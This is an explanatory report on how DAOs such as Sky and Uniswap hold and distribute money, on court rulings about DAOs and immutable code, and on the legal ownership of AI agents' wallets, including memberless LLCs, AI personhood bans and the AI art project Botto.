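A smart contract can hold USDC but not an ordinary US Treasury bill, which exists as an entry in accounts that banks and brokers keep. By 2022 MakerDAO had billions of dollars in USDC from its conversion desk. Circle invested the dollars behind those coins and kept the interest, so MakerDAO earned nothing. When US interest rates rose that year, MakerDAO's token holders voted to put $500 million into short-term Treasury bills and corporate bonds. A firm called Monetalis arranged the investment, and a trust created for the purpose held the securities.

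The token holders decided where the money should go, but the trustee held legal title to the bonds. A court could order a trustee to freeze the bonds or hand them over, and the code could not stop it. The same is true of the mortgages and energy projects that Sky's agents finance, since some company, fund or trust has to sign the loan and go to court if the borrower stops paying. Companies now sell tokens backed by Treasury bills. A contract can hold these tokens directly, but a company or fund still has to own the bills.

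Sky can therefore earn money outside crypto only with the help of legal persons. A fund with no legal owner could lend against ether indefinitely, but it would need a human institution to hold any asset whose ownership a registrar or court has to recognize.

### From buybacks to a reserve

Sky's surplus first goes into a buffer that absorbs losses on bad loans. Until March 2026, most of it then went to token holders. Four Pillars traced the route through Sky's code. A contract called the Kicker releases USDS from the buffer, and a second, the Splitter, passes it to a third, which buys Sky's governance token, SKY, and sends it to a set address. The contract makes these purchases on Uniswap, so Sky pays Uniswap's trading fees on each one. Holders who stake (lock up) their SKY also receive rewards.

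The voters can raise or lower these payouts by changing a few numbers in the code. On February 26, 2026, they cut staking rewards from 1 billion SKY every 180 days to 838 million. On March 14, they decided to build a reserve of $150 million before putting much more into buybacks and distributions. Sky Frontier Foundation's *April Financial & Operational Update* (2026) describes this as a shift "from capital distribution to capital retention".

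From the start of 2025 to the end of March 2026, Sky's surplus came to about $96 million. At the end of that period its collateral exceeded its obligations by only $63 million, so unless it began 2025 in deficit, at least $32 million had gone to token holders or other uses. By April and May 2026, Sky was keeping practically everything it earned. It earned about $20 million in those two months, and Sky Frontier Foundation's *May Financial & Operational Update* (2026) shows that its reserves rose by $21 million, to $72 million. By the end of June the reserves were $82.5 million.

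Sky also used some of its capital to expand. In April, Grove received $25 million in start-up money, and in May Sky led a $13.5 million funding round for Osero, which offers the savings rate to customers of wallets and banking apps. Osero must keep $10 million of that in reserve to protect its users and Sky from losses.

Sky needed a larger surplus to absorb losses. At the end of March it had $13.03 billion in collateral against $12.96 billion in obligations, so a loss of just under half a percent on its loans would have used up its own surplus. Agents' reserves give it some more protection, but even the full $150 million would be only 1.2 percent of what it owed, and banks usually have several times that proportion.

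### The withdrawals of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, users swapped more than $2 billion of USDS for USDC in a single day, according to CoinLab's *Sky Protocol sees over $2B of USDS redeemed in a day* (2026). They were reacting to a CoinDesk article about $518 million in suspicious transactions. Sky called the article misleading. Radar Digital's *USDS loses 40% of supply after US$ 2 billion in redemptions* (2026) reports that USDS still held its price of one dollar. The $2 billion was only about a sixth of the April supply, so if supply did fall by 40 percent, people must have kept withdrawing after the first day, or supply must already have dropped since the spring.

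The new reserve could have done little to meet these withdrawals. It is meant to cover loans that borrowers never repay, and it was less than a twentieth of what users withdrew that day. Sky could pay users because its conversion desk had enough USDC. Even a solvent lender can run out of available funds, and a DAO has no central bank to borrow from when that happens.

Depositors in a smaller Sky pool, stUSDS, had more trouble. By November 28, borrowers had taken 99.99 percent of the pool's $158.7 million, leaving almost nothing for depositors to withdraw. EconoTimes' *Rune-Linked Debt Leaves Sky’s stUSDS Pool 99.99% Utilized* (2026) reports that a wallet linked to Rune Christensen, Sky's co-founder, owed about $77.1 million, or 48 percent of the total borrowed. Two days later, after borrowers had repaid $69.4 million, Sky stopped new loans from the pool, according to EconoTimes' *Sky Sets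 stUSDS Debt Ceiling to Zero After $69.4 Million Repayments* (2026).

The withdrawals will probably also reduce Sky's income. If Four Pillars is right that the surplus grows in line with lending, the surplus should shrink as lending falls, and Sky will take longer to save the rest of the $150 million.

### Uniswap turns on its fees

Uniswap is a token exchange and does not lend or borrow. Users called liquidity providers deposit pairs of tokens, such as ether and USDC, into a shared pool, and traders pay a fee to swap one for the other. At 0.3 percent, the fee on a $10,000 trade is $30. Until the end of 2025, the liquidity providers got all $30, and holders of UNI, Uniswap's governance token, got nothing.

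UNI holders had long had the power to flip a "fee switch" that would send part of the $30 to the protocol, but they argued about it for years. ForkLog's *Uniswap Community Approves Major Protocol Economic Reform* attributes the delay to the SEC's strict line under its then chairman, Gary Gensler. A token that pays its holders from the work of a company looks much more like a security, which was also the SEC's objection to The DAO. The switch also carried a commercial risk, because liquidity providers who earn less can move their tokens to a rival exchange.

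Uniswap Labs, the company that developed the exchange, made money from it in those years by charging its own fee to people who traded through its website. UNI holders controlled the protocol but had no share in that fee.

In November 2025 Uniswap Labs and the nonprofit Uniswap Foundation proposed a package called "UNIfication". It had four main parts:

- The protocol would take part of the trading fees and use it to buy and burn UNI.
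- Revenue from Unichain, Uniswap's own blockchain, would also go to burning UNI, after certain costs.
- The treasury would burn 100 million UNI at once, to make up for the fees that the protocol could have collected since UNI began.
- Labs would drop its website fees, take over the Foundation's staff and duties, and receive a growth budget of 20 million UNI a year.

The vote closed on December 25, 2025, with 125,342,017 UNI in favor and 742 against, according to Coinspeaker's *Uniswap Approves 100M UNI Burn, Activates Fee Switch* (2025). The quorum, the minimum turnout for a valid vote, was 40 million UNI. After a mandatory two-day wait, anyone could trigger the changes.

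The 100 million UNI were worth about $590 million, according to Whale Alert's *Uniswap Passes 'UNIfication' Fee Switch Proposal* (2025), but Uniswap did not spend that money. The tokens were in its own treasury, so burning them was like a company cancelling shares it had never sold. Holders gained the certainty that nobody would ever sell those tokens or vote with them. UNI rose about 2.5 percent after the vote, which suggests that investors had expected the result or did not think the burn was worth much.

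Using fee income to buy and burn tokens is different because money leaves the business. Suppose the protocol collects $1 million in fees and spends it on UNI, which it then burns. The sellers get $1 million in cash, and everyone who keeps their UNI owns a slightly larger share of the remaining tokens. A $1 million dividend would cost Uniswap the same, but the cash would go to all holders.

The growth budget counteracts the burn. At $5.92, the price just after the vote, its 20 million UNI were worth about $118 million. Traders were paying about $600 million a year in fees, so the protocol would have to take about a fifth of them, or make up the difference from Unichain, just to buy back as many tokens as it gives to Labs. If it takes in less and Labs sells what it receives, the number of UNI in circulation will rise despite the burn.

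The new income goes to burning tokens, so Uniswap saves none of it. According to Keyrock, Uniswap still had almost no stablecoins in February 2026, two months after the vote. It will have to fund any future spending by issuing more UNI from the treasury or by voting to stop the burning.

### A nonprofit that makes its members richer

A few months before the fee vote, UNI holders agreed to adopt a legal wrapper called a decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA, which Wyoming created in a law that took effect in July 2024. A DUNA needs at least 100 members and a common nonprofit purpose. It can own property, sign contracts, pay taxes and go to court in its own name. Membership alone does not make someone personally liable for its debts, a protection that members of a DAO without a wrapper may lack.

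A DUNA may run a business and make a profit, but it must use the profit for its nonprofit purpose and may not pay dividends to its members. It can pay them reasonable amounts for their work, which can include taking part in governance. If Uniswap's treasury belongs to its DUNA, the treasury has a clear legal owner, and no person has a right to a dividend from it.

Even with a ban on dividends, members can benefit from Uniswap's income through the burn. If the burn raises the price of UNI, holders can sell their tokens for more. This makes the arrangement less like capital that owes its gains to nobody. It is uncertain how a court would treat a claim that the burn is a disguised dividend. The members who vote on how to use the income also hold the tokens that would gain, so the ban gives them little reason to save it.

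### How few people decide

*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) measured voting power in October 2026 in DAOs listed on Tally, a voting platform where token holders can have a delegate vote on their behalf. In the median DAO, the largest delegate had about 42 percent of delegated votes, two delegates were enough for a majority, and the ten largest had 98 percent.

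Quorums are meant to stop a small group from deciding for everyone. But in 24 of the 38 DAOs where delegates had enough votes to reach the quorum, the largest delegate could reach it alone. In another eleven, the quorum was larger than all the delegated votes combined, so those DAOs could not pass anything unless more holders delegated. Median turnout was about 4 percent of all tokens.

Madhwal and colleagues point out that a delegate who can meet a quorum may still lose the vote, and that large delegates do not necessarily work together. Their sample also leaves out DAOs that vote only off the blockchain. Even so, the members of the typical DAO in the sample do not seem to be equals.

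Uniswap votes usually draw less than 10 percent of its tokens, according to *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), though the fee vote drew about an eighth of the original 1 billion UNI. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) looked at the five largest voters in each of 48 Uniswap votes from September 2020 to April 2022 and found that power was highly concentrated, though slowly becoming less so. *New Online Communities* (2023) summarizes a study of MakerDAO votes from 2019 to 2021, which found that centralized voting affected the protocol's financial stability and growth. Sky's voters now include Stablecoin Development Corporation, a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange and one of the largest holders of SKY.

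Insiders can also profit when a DAO pays out nothing. *Slaying the Dragon* cites research showing that managers of DAO proposals traded on what they knew and beat the market by 9.5 percent, while other voters made no significant short-term gain. A separate analysis of 872 DAOs found that in about 8 percent of them, project insiders had enough votes on average to decide the outcome alone.

### Keeping the money or paying it out

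Since March 2026 Sky has kept far more than it has paid to its token holders. Spark, the Sky agent that lends to crypto markets, also keeps most of its profit. In the first quarter of 2026 it earned $3.74 million and spent about $986,000 on its first buybacks, according to a Blockworks report. Its USDS treasury grew by 23 percent that quarter, to $36 million. Uniswap uses its new fee income to burn tokens and pays for growth by handing out tokens from its treasury.

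The Sky Frontier Foundation argues for retaining income because a stablecoin needs the trust of large institutions. It says these institutions now examine a protocol's finances much more closely before investing, and that a reserve protects USDS holders if loans go bad. On this view, token holders give up some income now for a bigger business later.

Keyrock makes a broader case for saving. The treasuries in its sample were worth less than half of their earlier peak 57 percent of the time, while their bills stayed the same. A project with stablecoins can keep paying its developers through a slump without having to sell its token at a low price or cut its spending. Keyrock calculates that the 25 treasuries together earn $6.6 million a year from their investments and could earn $84.7 million if they invested 30 percent of their assets at a yield of 5 percent. Many of them would first have to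 exchange some of their own tokens for assets that pay a yield.

Supporters of payouts ask what a token is for if its holders never receive anything. SKY has performed poorly despite record revenue, and DL News' *DeFi lender Sky hits $124m revenue record. Yet token holders aren’t impressed* found its holders unhappy about the missing buybacks. Supporters of Uniswap's burn describe it as a loop in which more trading means fewer tokens. ForkLog reports that Uniswap's founder, Hayden Adams, said the package would lay the foundation for a decade of growth. Burning the income also avoids the problem Nouns had, where an unspent treasury attracted traders who wanted to break it up.

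Some of the disagreement comes from the difference between the two businesses. Sky owes billions of dollars to the people who hold its stablecoin, so it needs capital to absorb losses. At Uniswap the liquidity providers own the tokens in the pools and bear the trading losses, so the protocol has fewer losses to cover. It still needs software, security and lawyers, and has chosen to pay for them mostly in UNI, which will buy less if its price falls.

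Sky's savings also have a target, a $150 million reserve that the March vote put ahead of near-term payouts without ruling out later ones. Once Sky reaches that figure, its largest holders will have to choose again between expanding the business and buying back their own tokens, and they can restore buybacks with a single vote.

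## What courts have said about property held by code

Uniswap's and Sky's token holders can vote to change where the money goes, so a court can order them to move it. The developers of some other smart contracts have given up the power to change them, which leaves a court with nobody to order. In 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the government could not freeze contracts like these under sanctions law, because nobody can own them. Courts have been much more willing to hold someone responsible where members could vote on the software or the treasury.

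### Tornado Cash and its pools

Tornado Cash is a "mixer", a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hides where money came from. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), the appeals court's opinion, explains how it works. A user sends a fixed amount, say 100 ether, to a pool contract and receives a password. Whoever has the password can later use it to withdraw 100 ether to any address. Anyone reading the ledger can match the deposit to the withdrawal if only one person has used the pool, but the match is very hard to make if thousands have.

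Withdrawing requires a network fee, and a user who sends ether to the new address to pay it may reveal the connection between that address and their old one. Middlemen called relayers prevent this by paying the fee themselves, then deducting it and their own charge from the withdrawal.

Tornado Cash's developers, who included Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov, put its contracts on Ethereum in 2019 and at first could still update the pools. In 2020 they gave up that power in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could alter, remove or switch off the pools. The developers then announced a DAO with its own token, TORN. Token holders could vote on new projects and optional features but had no power over the pools. A separate contract, which could still be changed, kept a register of relayers. It charged them a fee on most withdrawals and passed the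 fee to TORN holders who had locked up their tokens to vote.

North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash to launder stolen cryptocurrency. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, which barred Americans from dealing with its contracts. Six users sued, including one who had used it to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. The trial judge sided with the government, but the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision on November 26, 2024.

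### Why nobody could own the pools

The main sanctions statute, from 1977, lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The users argued that Tornado Cash was not a foreign national or person, that the pools were not property, and that Tornado Cash had no interest in them. The appeals court ruled for the users on the second argument alone.

Property ordinarily means something a person can own, and an owner can usually keep others out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the pools, which kept running even under sanctions, and the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money.

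The government pointed to its own regulations, which count contracts and services "of any nature" as property. Willett replied that a contract needs two parties and that a user of the pools deals only with software. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, whose owner makes a standing offer to anyone with coins. But the owner of a vending machine can restock or unplug it, and Tornado Cash's developers had no such control over the pools. Willett understood "services" to mean human effort, and considered the pools a tool that people use to provide a service.

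The government also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools, much as an inventor profits from a patent. The court answered that the fees came from the register of relayers, and that the government had not shown that any foreign holder had locked up TORN to receive them. The court thus separated two parts of what was in practice one business, since nobody would pay a relayer if there were no pool to withdraw from. But the developers could disconnect the register, while sanctions on the pools could deter only users who chose to obey them.

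### How far the ruling reaches

The decision covers only smart contracts that nobody can change. Willett accepted that people can own contracts that can be changed. He did not decide whether Tornado Cash counts as an "entity" or whether it could have an interest in code it does not control. The ruling interprets the word "property" in sanctions law, which Congress can rewrite, and it binds only the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

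The ruling also concerns the program, not the money inside it. Suppose 500 people each deposit 100 ether in a pool and 450 of them withdraw. The pool then contains 5,000 ether, and the holders of the other 50 passwords can collect all of it. The pool charges nothing and earns nothing. No person controls the pool, but people have a claim to every coin in it, and the court did not suggest that they had stopped owning their deposits.

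The government removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on March 21, 2025, according to the US Treasury Department's *Notice* (2025) to the trial court. It said it was using its discretion and mentioned the "novel legal and policy issues" that such sanctions raise, according to WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025). The government then argued that the delisting made the case moot, while the users still wanted a judgment, as Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* describes. In April the trial judge ruled for the users, held the sanctions unlawful and barred the government from enforcing them.

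The delisting covered Tornado Cash's website as well as its contracts, which was more than the appeals court had required. As a result, the government did not face a ruling on whether it could sanction the parts that people still controlled.

### The people who wrote the code

Semenov stayed on the sanctions list, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* (2025). Both he and Storm face US charges. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors said they wanted to retry him on the other two charges.

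In May 2024 Dutch judges sentenced Pertsev to 64 months in prison for money laundering, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction* (2024). They held him responsible because Tornado Cash worked as he and his co-founders had designed it. He left pretrial detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. The DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026) reports that the court had not set a date for the hearing, which might take place in 2027.

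Pertsev's lawyer, Judith de Boer, asks whether someone who cannot change a program should answer forever for what strangers do with it. She compares Pertsev to a carmaker whose car a bank robber uses to escape. The comparison fits the pools better than the business as a whole, because the developers also worked on a website and the relayer system after 2020. The Dutch conviction shows that giving up control of a program does not necessarily protect the person who released it. Anyone launching an ownerless business would have to accept that risk, stay anonymous or make sure the program did nothing illegal.

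### Ooki DAO: papers in a chat box

Ooki DAO ran a trading service where people could bet on crypto prices with borrowed money. A company called bZeroX opened the service in 2019 and held administrator keys that let it rewrite the code, suspend trading and direct customers' funds. In August 2021 the company's founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed the keys to the DAO. The service worked as before, but its fees now went to a treasury, and token holders voted on how to use the keys. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US financial regulator, alleged that the founders wanted to put the business out of regulators' reach.

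A court normally cannot proceed until the defendant has received the legal papers, and Ooki DAO had no office or known representative. So on September 22, 2022, the CFTC sent the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them on its forum, where members were soon discussing what to do. The judge accepted this as valid service (Orrick, 2022).

Two investment firms and two crypto advocacy groups asked Judge Orrick to reconsider. They argued that a DAO is a technology, so suing one is like suing the internet. Orrick rejected this in *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022). He reasoned that the CFTC could have sued bZeroX for how it used the keys, so it could sue the DAO for the same thing now that token holders decided how to use them. To be safe, he also had the CFTC serve Bean and Kistner, since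 both held tokens.

Nobody defended Ooki DAO in court, likely because anyone who did might have become personally liable, according to Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*. Because there was no defense, Judge Orrick assumed that the CFTC's allegations were true and decided the case by default in June 2023. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) treats Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association, which makes it a "person" that can break commodities law.

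According to the CFTC (2023), Judge Orrick imposed a $643,542 penalty and a permanent trading ban, and ordered web hosts to take down the DAO's site. Ifrah Law notes that he did not require anyone to shut down the trading program on the blockchain. Web hosts will obey a court order, but releasing money from the DAO's treasury required a vote of the token holders.

The judgment is weak as precedent because nobody argued the other side. The CFTC's separate settlement with Bean and Kistner may worry DAO members more. The two founders and their company paid $250,000, and the agency found the founders liable for the DAO's debts as members. In the agency's view, a token holder becomes a member by voting. CFTC Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because this definition would discourage people from taking part in governance. The definition would also let a large holder who never votes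 share in a DAO's income without sharing the risk.

### Lido DAO and its investors

Lido lets people stake ether without running the necessary computers themselves, and its DAO keeps part of the rewards. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's governance token on the open market and lost money. In December 2023 he sued Lido, arguing that it should have registered the token as a security. He also sued four investment firms that held the token, arguing that they were Lido's business partners and therefore liable for what it did.

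Lido did not answer, but a company called Dolphin CL appeared in court to argue that no partnership existed. Dolphin described the DAO as "just autonomous software that runs without human management", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025).

Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed on November 18, 2024, eight days before the Tornado Cash decision. Under California law, people who carry on a business together for profit can be partners even if they never meant to be. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) explains that the ruling relied mainly on the claim that the investors had "meaningfully participated" in running the DAO. Chhabria let the case continue against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, and dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures because Samuels had alleged too little about its role.

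At that stage, as DL News points out, Samuels only had to describe a partnership adequately, not prove that one existed. The stakes are still high because each general partner can owe all of a partnership's debts. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that someone who buys a token on the market could take on liabilities from before they joined. It suggests using a legal wrapper, such as a corporation.

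People in the industry complained that even posting in a forum might now make someone liable, though the dismissal of Robot Ventures suggests that Chhabria required more than that. A 2023 ruling in another California case, over a theft from bZx DAO (as Ooki DAO was then called), went further than his. As Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* summarizes it, anyone who held the governance token at the time was potentially liable for the whole loss. Both rulings were preliminary. Holding a token, voting with it and helping to run the business are therefore all possible grounds for liability, and no appeals court has ruled on which of them is enough.

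### Code nobody can change and money that voters can direct

In Ooki and Lido, people could decide what happened next, and the judges did not let them avoid responsibility by calling the arrangement software. In the Tornado Cash case, nobody could make further decisions about the pools. The decisions in these cases are consistent, but they apply different laws, and no court has combined them into a general rule.

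Many projects combine code that nobody can change with funds that people control. Suppose an unchangeable lending contract sends a tenth of its interest to a treasury, and token holders vote on how to spend it. On the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, the government could probably freeze the treasury if a foreign target had an interest in it, but not the lending contract. A regulator could sue the voters over how they spend the income. It would be harder to blame them for loans they cannot stop, unless they had also launched or promoted the service.

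Some laws push DAOs toward code that people can change. Wyoming's 2021 statute on DAO companies, for instance, requires smart contracts to be upgradable. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) points out that such a requirement may expose a DAO to sanctions that unchangeable contracts would escape.

No court appears to have ruled on an unchangeable contract that earns money, reinvests it and never pays anyone. The Tornado Cash decision would help the contract's creator argue that the program is not property. But people can own the coins inside it, so a judge would look for their owner. Under traditional trust law, a gift to a private trust with no beneficiary usually fails and the property goes back to the giver. The creator might therefore still own coins that nobody can reach, as James Howells does. The fund would then have a legal owner,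 but no human could control it or collect its gains, so it could keep growing as long as the program made money.

A large AI model needs computers that somebody owns, unlike the pools, which follow fixed rules that the blockchain runs by itself. Even if nobody could change the contract holding the money, a court could order the computers' owner to shut off the model that decides how to spend it.

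### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed a way to give software a legal owner that no human owns. His 2014 essay *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, an American business form whose owners are called members. Members can write most of an LLC's rules themselves in an operating agreement. Bayern's method goes like this:

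1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program decides.
3. The person transfers the program and some money to the company.
4. The person resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

An LLC can own property, sign contracts and go to court. The program could do all of this through the company, although no law recognizes the program itself as a person. The company would legally own the money, and no human would be in control or entitled to the gains.

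The method depends on the last step. Under the uniform LLC act, which many US states have adopted in some form, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. Delaware's statute, by contrast, generally requires a new member to join if the company is to survive. Bayern suggested that if a state required members, two LLCs could each be the other's only member. He chose LLCs because the rules on management are stricter for corporations. In Delaware, for example, every corporate director must be a human being.

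Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted that the method works and argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that this was dangerous. LoPucki expected software-run companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. The threat of prison, which restrains many people, would not deter a program. Having a company would also give the program an identity, so it could trade and build up wealth while customers and suppliers assumed a person was in charge.

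LoPucki doubted that governments could prevent this. They often do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company can avoid one state's rules by moving to another. States also compete for registration fees, which discourages them from asking questions. In 2021, the United States passed a law requiring most small companies to report the people who own or control them. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the problem LoPucki described remains.

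Other scholars doubt that the method would work. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, argued in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that a court would read an LLC statute as a whole, and that such statutes assume a company has members. On this view, Bayern's method relies on an unintended gap in the wording that judges would not respect. Bayern replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that courts usually enforce business statutes as written, and that finding the result strange is not a legal reason to block it.

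In *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller expected software to take over the management of some companies, particularly specialized subsidiaries, while people kept the shares. They worried less about who was a member than about who would pay for any damage, and considered stricter liability and compulsory insurance. Insurance would also help against the criminal companies LoPucki described, at least if banks and suppliers refused to deal with uninsured companies.

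No court appears to have ruled on a memberless LLC run by software, so Bayern's argument is untested. Such a company would also face practical obstacles outside court. To get a US tax number, it must name a human "responsible party". It needs a registered agent to receive legal papers, and most states charge an annual fee or require regular reports. The default tax rules cover LLCs with one owner or several, but have no category for an LLC with none. The software could pay people to handle these matters, but they could stop cooperating or go to the authorities.

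Many charities and foundations have no owners or members and can hold property for centuries, but they have human directors or trustees, whom a court can remove or order to act. The foundation planned for Truth Terminal, a chatbot that received a fortune in tokens, would be an arrangement of this type. Bayern's proposal removes the human manager as well, and the law is much less used to that than to a lack of owners. Uniswap's legal wrapper, the DUNA, would not suit his purpose because it must have members.

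### Who owns an AI agent's wallet

Without a company of some kind, the money in an AI agent's wallet has to belong to someone other than the agent. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that an AI system cannot be the author of a copyrighted work. The court reasoned in part that a copyright belongs to the author from the start and that a machine cannot own property.

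The developer of an AI agent probably owns the assets in the agent's wallet unless an agreement provides otherwise, as it might when investors supplied the money or the agent was trading for a customer. Stolen funds do not become the developer's property just because the agent uses them.

An agent can make deals without being a legal person. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract that binds the people or companies using them, even if no human reviews it. In California, since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

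Tax liability also falls on the owner. The IRS, the US tax authority, treats cryptocurrency as property and has no legal way to tax a program as a separate taxpayer. If a customer pays an agent $10,000 in tokens for a job and the agent later sells them for $14,000, the developer has $10,000 of income and then a $4,000 gain, even if they never looked at the wallet.

A developer who cannot reach the money has a better argument against paying tax on it. In a 2023 ruling on staking rewards, the IRS said that tokens become income when the taxpayer gains "dominion and control" over them, meaning the ability to sell or transfer them. A developer who sealed the key inside a processor where nobody can read it may lack that ability, while anyone with a copy of the key has it. The IRS might reply that people cannot avoid tax by building a machine to receive their income, and the courts have not settled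 the point.

If the developer dies, the wallet and the software go to the developer's heirs, like a car or a bank account. The executor has to find the key, pay any tax and decide whether to keep the agent running. Meanwhile, an agent with prepaid servers might keep trading for months, and its profits and losses would belong to the estate. If nobody can find the key, the heirs are in the same position as Howells. If the developer has no heirs, the state can usually claim the property, but it would also need the key.

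Under the traditional common-law rule, owners abandon a thing only if they intend to give it up for good, and then the next person to take possession can become its owner. A developer who forgets about an agent and stops paying its server bill may not have had that intent. A hosting company that finds the key on an old disk could move the coins, but that would not make it their owner. Unclaimed-property laws give the state custody of forgotten accounts at banks and crypto exchanges, but they rely on an institution to hand the money over, and a private wallet has none. If the developer's company is dissolved in England, its property passes to the Crown, which would own the agent's wallet but have no means of opening it.

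### Laws that deny AI systems personhood

Several US states passed laws ruling out AI personhood before anyone could ask a court for it: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws also exclude animals and parts of the natural environment, and legislators seem to have been at least as worried about the campaign for the legal rights of rivers as about AI.

More recent bills address AI in greater detail. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and deny them legal personhood. It would also bar them from owning property, including financial accounts and digital assets, and from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. Anything an AI system produced or earned would belong to the people or organizations responsible for it. A Missouri bill from the same year, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, has similar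 provisions. Oklahoma's House Bill 3546, introduced in early 2026, would also bar personhood for AI.

A ban on AI personhood alone would probably not stop Bayern's method, because the legal person in his scheme is the company. Ohio's bill would come much closer to stopping it, because it also covers management. But as LoPucki pointed out, a company can register in one state and do business in another, so a founder could look for a state without such a rule.

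No country appears to have made an AI system a legal person. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", but by 2020 it had concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. In Britain, the Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) raised the idea again as a possible way to fill gaps in liability, without recommending it. An AI system that took over its developer's liability would need property of its own to pay for the harm it caused.

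## Botto and ai16z: AI systems that work for token holders

Botto is an AI artist that has sold more than $6 million worth of pictures since 2021 and was still selling work in 2026. ai16z, which opened in October 2024, was an investment fund that planned to have an AI agent manage it. Both had governance tokens whose holders stood to gain from what the software earned. The ai16z fund had only about $1 million in assets in its first days, yet its token was briefly worth about $2.5 billion. Its founder declared the token dead in August 2026.

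### How Botto makes and sells pictures

Mario Klingemann, a German artist who works with neural networks, set out the idea for Botto in a white paper and created it with a software collective called ElevenYellow. CNN's Chung and Holland describe the weekly routine in *This artist has made millions of dollars. And it’s not even human*. A program writes text prompts for image-generation models such as Stable Diffusion, which produce up to 70,000 images a day. Each week the program presents 350 of them to BottoDAO, an online community whose members vote for their favorites. The DAO auctions the winner as an NFT on SuperRare, an online art market. The program also uses the votes as feedback, so members' tastes influence what it makes next.

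BottoDAO has more than 28,000 members, of whom about 5,000 are active. Anyone can join, but only people with at least 100 BOTTO, the project's token, share in the proceeds. In March 2026 that many tokens cost less than $6. Members with more tokens get more votes. In 2026 members rejected *BIP-95*, a proposal by MannyBotto to limit how many voting points one wallet could give to a single picture.

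Botto started near the height of the NFT craze. Its first picture, *Asymmetrical Liberation*, sold in October 2021 for 79.4 ether, about $325,000, and the next for about $430,000. Then the NFT market collapsed, and Fortune (2023) reported in April that Botto's latest work had sold for just under $14,000.

Since then, a few special sales have brought in much of the money. In October 2024, Sotheby's auctioned six lots for $351,600 (Botto, 2024). An early work called *Err Hold* sold for 100 ether, or more than $333,000, in 2025 (Kedefors, 2026, *Art Basel Hong Kong featured an AI and digital art exhibit*). Botto's review of that year lists total revenue of 644.7 ether, or $1.84 million, before marketplace fees, with more than 15 percent coming from *Err Hold*.

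### One sale, from bid to payout

Suppose a collector wins a weekly auction with a bid of 10 ether. Under the rules in Botto's *Auction*, the money goes to four places:

- SuperRare keeps 1.5 ether as its fee.
- The treasury gets 4.25 ether.
- Members who voted that week share 3.4 ether.
- Another 0.85 ether goes to members with "karma", which they earn through comments and other useful activity.

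A member who cast 1 percent of the week's voting points gets 1 percent of the voters' share. Karma payments come at the end of each 13-week artistic phase, which Botto calls a "period". Since a vote in 2025, the DAO has paid both rewards in BOTTO, which it buys on an exchange. The purchases support the token's price, much like a buyback and burn, but the tokens go to active members instead of being destroyed, so a holder who never takes part gets none. If the collector later resells the picture, the treasury also gets a 10 percent commission.

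Members have changed the division several times. The table leaves out SuperRare's fee.

| | Members | Treasury | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch, 2021 | none directly | none | 100% to buy and burn BOTTO |
| After an early vote | none directly | 100% | treasury burns BOTTO of equal value |
| 2023–2024 | 50% | 50% | |
| Until fall 2025 | 40% | 40% | 20% to a pool for trading BOTTO |
| Since fall 2025 | 50% | 50% | |

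Under the launch rule, Botto's treasury held only its own token, so it had little it could readily spend. According to the BottoDAO proposal to change the rule, other traders could also buy just ahead of Botto's purchases, so each purchase burned fewer tokens than it should have. Botto's members gave up an arrangement much like the one Uniswap's voters chose in 2025 because they wanted money for growth.

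### What the software decides

The program writes the prompts, and members have gradually let it make more of the artistic choices. In 2025 they voted to let it choose its own descriptions and themes. The first theme it picked on its own was "Collapse Aesthetics". It also selects a picture without a vote in the last week of each period. By early 2026, eight of these pictures were in the treasury, and MannyBotto proposed in *BIP-91B* to price them at around $20,000 each.

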